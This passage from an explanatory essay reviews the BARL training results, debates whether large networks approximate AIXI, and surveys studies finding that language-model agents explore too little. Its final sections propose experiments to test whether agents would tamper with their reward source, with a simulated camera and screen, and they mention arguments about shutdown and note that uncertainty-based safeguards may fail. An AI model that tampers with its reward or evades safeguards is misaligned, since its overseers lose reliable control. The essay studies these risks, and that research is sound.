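$$\pi(y_i \mid s_t) \prod_{k<t} e^{-\beta\,|r_k - r_{i,k}|}$$

where $\pi(y_i \mid s_t)$ is the model's probability for that answer after the reasoning so far, $r_k$ the actual reward for step $k$, and $r_{i,k}$ the reward the hypothesis predicted.

4. Training strengthens the steps that have a high value when averaged over the hypotheses with these weights.

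Suppose a step makes a wrong answer 50 percentage points more likely but leaves the probability of the true answer unchanged. With β = 1, as in the experiments, the weight of the wrong answer is multiplied by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. The model thus learns to switch strategy when an approach that looked promising isn't working.

#### What it gained

Zhang and colleagues compared BARL with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only the final answer, and with a "progress" method that also rewards each step but considers only the true answer. The table shows the average accuracy on four sets of maths problems, in percent:

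| Model | Before training | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

BARL gained only 0.6 or 0.7 points over the progress method, the comparison that best isolates the effect of considering several hypotheses. The standard deviation over three training runs was between 0.1 and 0.4 points, so the gain for the Llama model is hard to distinguish from noise. The savings in computation were larger, with BARL needing up to 39% fewer tokens than the progress method and up to 50% fewer than GRPO for the smallest model.

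These results show that a Bayes-adaptive training objective can be useful, but they don't show that the trained models are Bayes-optimal. The reward for each step depends on the true answer, which the model doesn't have after training, so it has to judge for itself whether an approach is failing. The agent in the tree, by contrast, finds out at every leaf.

Backtracking was a poor sign of effective exploration. The smallest model backtracked more often before training than after, even though it was much less accurate before training. Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure the model's uncertainty with several value estimates trained on different data, but these failed to capture it, probably because they shared most of their parameters. Any safeguard that relies on a neural network's estimates of its own uncertainty could fail in a similar way.

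### Is AIXI a fair idealisation of large networks?

Few developers deliberately train for Bayes-optimality, so the case for applying the theory more widely depends on similarities between large networks and AIXI. Ebtekar and Cohen consider AIXI suitable for modelling advanced agents because it can be viewed as an idealisation of the simplicity bias of large neural networks. This bias is a network's tendency to end up with a fairly simple way of fitting its training data, out of countless possible ones.

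Some theoretical work supports this. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the ability to approximate any function can't explain why networks do well on new data, because histograms have that ability too. Part of the explanation may be that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute, as Buzaglo and colleagues proved. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, which developers often do anyway, amounts to a strong prior for short programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) goes further and claims that training a language model approximates the universal prior, but its argument is a mathematical construction and doesn't measure the probability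 that any real model assigns to any hypothesis.

Genewein and colleagues make the case more carefully. They say that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as compression with limited resources, and that the theory of AIXI suggests adding explicit planning to such a predictor to get a general agent. They leave open how far current agents do this, and say that a significant gap remains between theory and practice. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so they compare it to a network's architecture and training procedure together. A fair comparison with a trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data first.

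Critics doubt that the simplicity networks favour is the same as the simplicity the universal prior favours. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) accepts that networks have a bias that suits the data people train them on, but says it is not very useful, "or even meaningful", to call this bias a proxy for the universal prior. A bias towards functions that are simple under one particular compression algorithm is a fact about that algorithm, and only a starting point for explaining why networks generalise. The choice of universal machine raised the same difficulty.

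The gap between predicting and acting matters more for safety. Even if a network shared AIXI's preference for simple hypotheses, we couldn't tell what it would explore, because that depends on which universal prior it has. A simplicity bias makes the theory's account of prediction more plausible, but the arguments about traps, tampering and shutdown depend on its account of action.

### How language-model agents explore

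Recent studies mostly find that trained systems explore too little. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models three interactive tasks with a limited number of steps. The models often did significantly worse than simple rules that explore first and then exploit, and they gained little from being given more steps. An agent that explores well should benefit from extra steps, as the agent with the unknown arm did.

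Splitting the budget into several independent runs improved the models' performance. This is hard to reconcile with Bayes-optimality, at least for an agent whose prior matches the tasks. Such an agent couldn't gain from splitting, because in a single run with the whole budget it could do everything the separate runs would do and also use what it learned along the way. The models also performed better when they periodically summarised events so far, which suggests that they have some trouble keeping track of evidence.

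*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) also finds that a lack of exploration limits agents more than trouble retrieving what they have seen. It attributes this to training that favours finishing a task in as few interactions as possible. If so, these agents may be behaving sensibly for the tasks they trained on, where exploring mostly wasted steps. Their effective prior and horizon would then be wrong for tasks that reward exploration.

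Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) give more direct evidence of such a prior in *Semantic Bandits*. They studied slot machines whose levers have meaningful names, and found that informative names make language models explore less. This helps when the names match the rewards, but severely hurts performance when they don't. A Bayesian agent that had learned from internet text would also expect more from a lever called "jackpot" than from one called "broken", so relying on names is not irrational in itself. But an agent that keeps trusting a name after many pulls without a reward either has an extremely strong prior or isn't updating properly.

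These measurements describe models available at the time, and newer ones may explore better. Some also don't measure exploration in the Bayesian sense. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) places agents in three environments for up to 100 steps with no task except to gather useful information. It counts how many preset checkpoints they discover and tests how much their exploration helps a fixed model, Qwen3-4B, with later tasks. The second measure is closer to the value of information, because a Bayes-optimal agent would skip any checkpoint that was unlikely to affect a later choice.

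### Evidence that could separate the two views

Defenders of the Bayes-optimal model can attribute a trained system's poor exploration to an unfavourable prior. Even AIXI may stop exploring too soon, and nearly any behaviour is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. An experimenter can rule out this explanation by telling the system the prior. Bandit problems suit such experiments because they isolate the choice between exploring and exploiting, as *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) notes.

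For instance, the prompt could state that one arm always pays 0.55, that every payout rate for the other is equally likely, and that ten pulls remain. The Bayes-optimal agent would try the unknown arm first, but if only one pull remained, it would take the known arm. If a model understands and believes the prompt but makes the same choice in both cases, a different prior can't explain the error. The order of results shouldn't matter either, so a model that acts differently after a win then a loss than after a loss then a win isn't tracking the right belief.

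The views also predict different trends. If AIXI is the limit that capable systems approach, then models should get closer to the calculated optimum as they become more capable, even on tasks unlike those in their training. If the deficit comes mainly from training that rewards quick completion, more capable models could keep it until developers change the training. The weak gains that JafariRaviz and colleagues found don't show which trend holds, because they came from giving the same model more steps rather than from using a more capable one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* calls for measuring how strong the simplicity bias of successful architectures is before training.

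None of these tests covers the improbable hypotheses that many of the safety arguments depend on. A test that covered them could give an agent a harmless simulated version of the camera and the screen, state the probability that its reward comes from the camera, and vary the number of steps left. The earlier calculation gives the thresholds above which a Bayes-optimal agent would run the experiment with the sheet of paper. If an agent's choices followed these thresholds, that would be good evidence that the argument about reward tampering applies to it, provided that it was trying to maximise the simulated reward.
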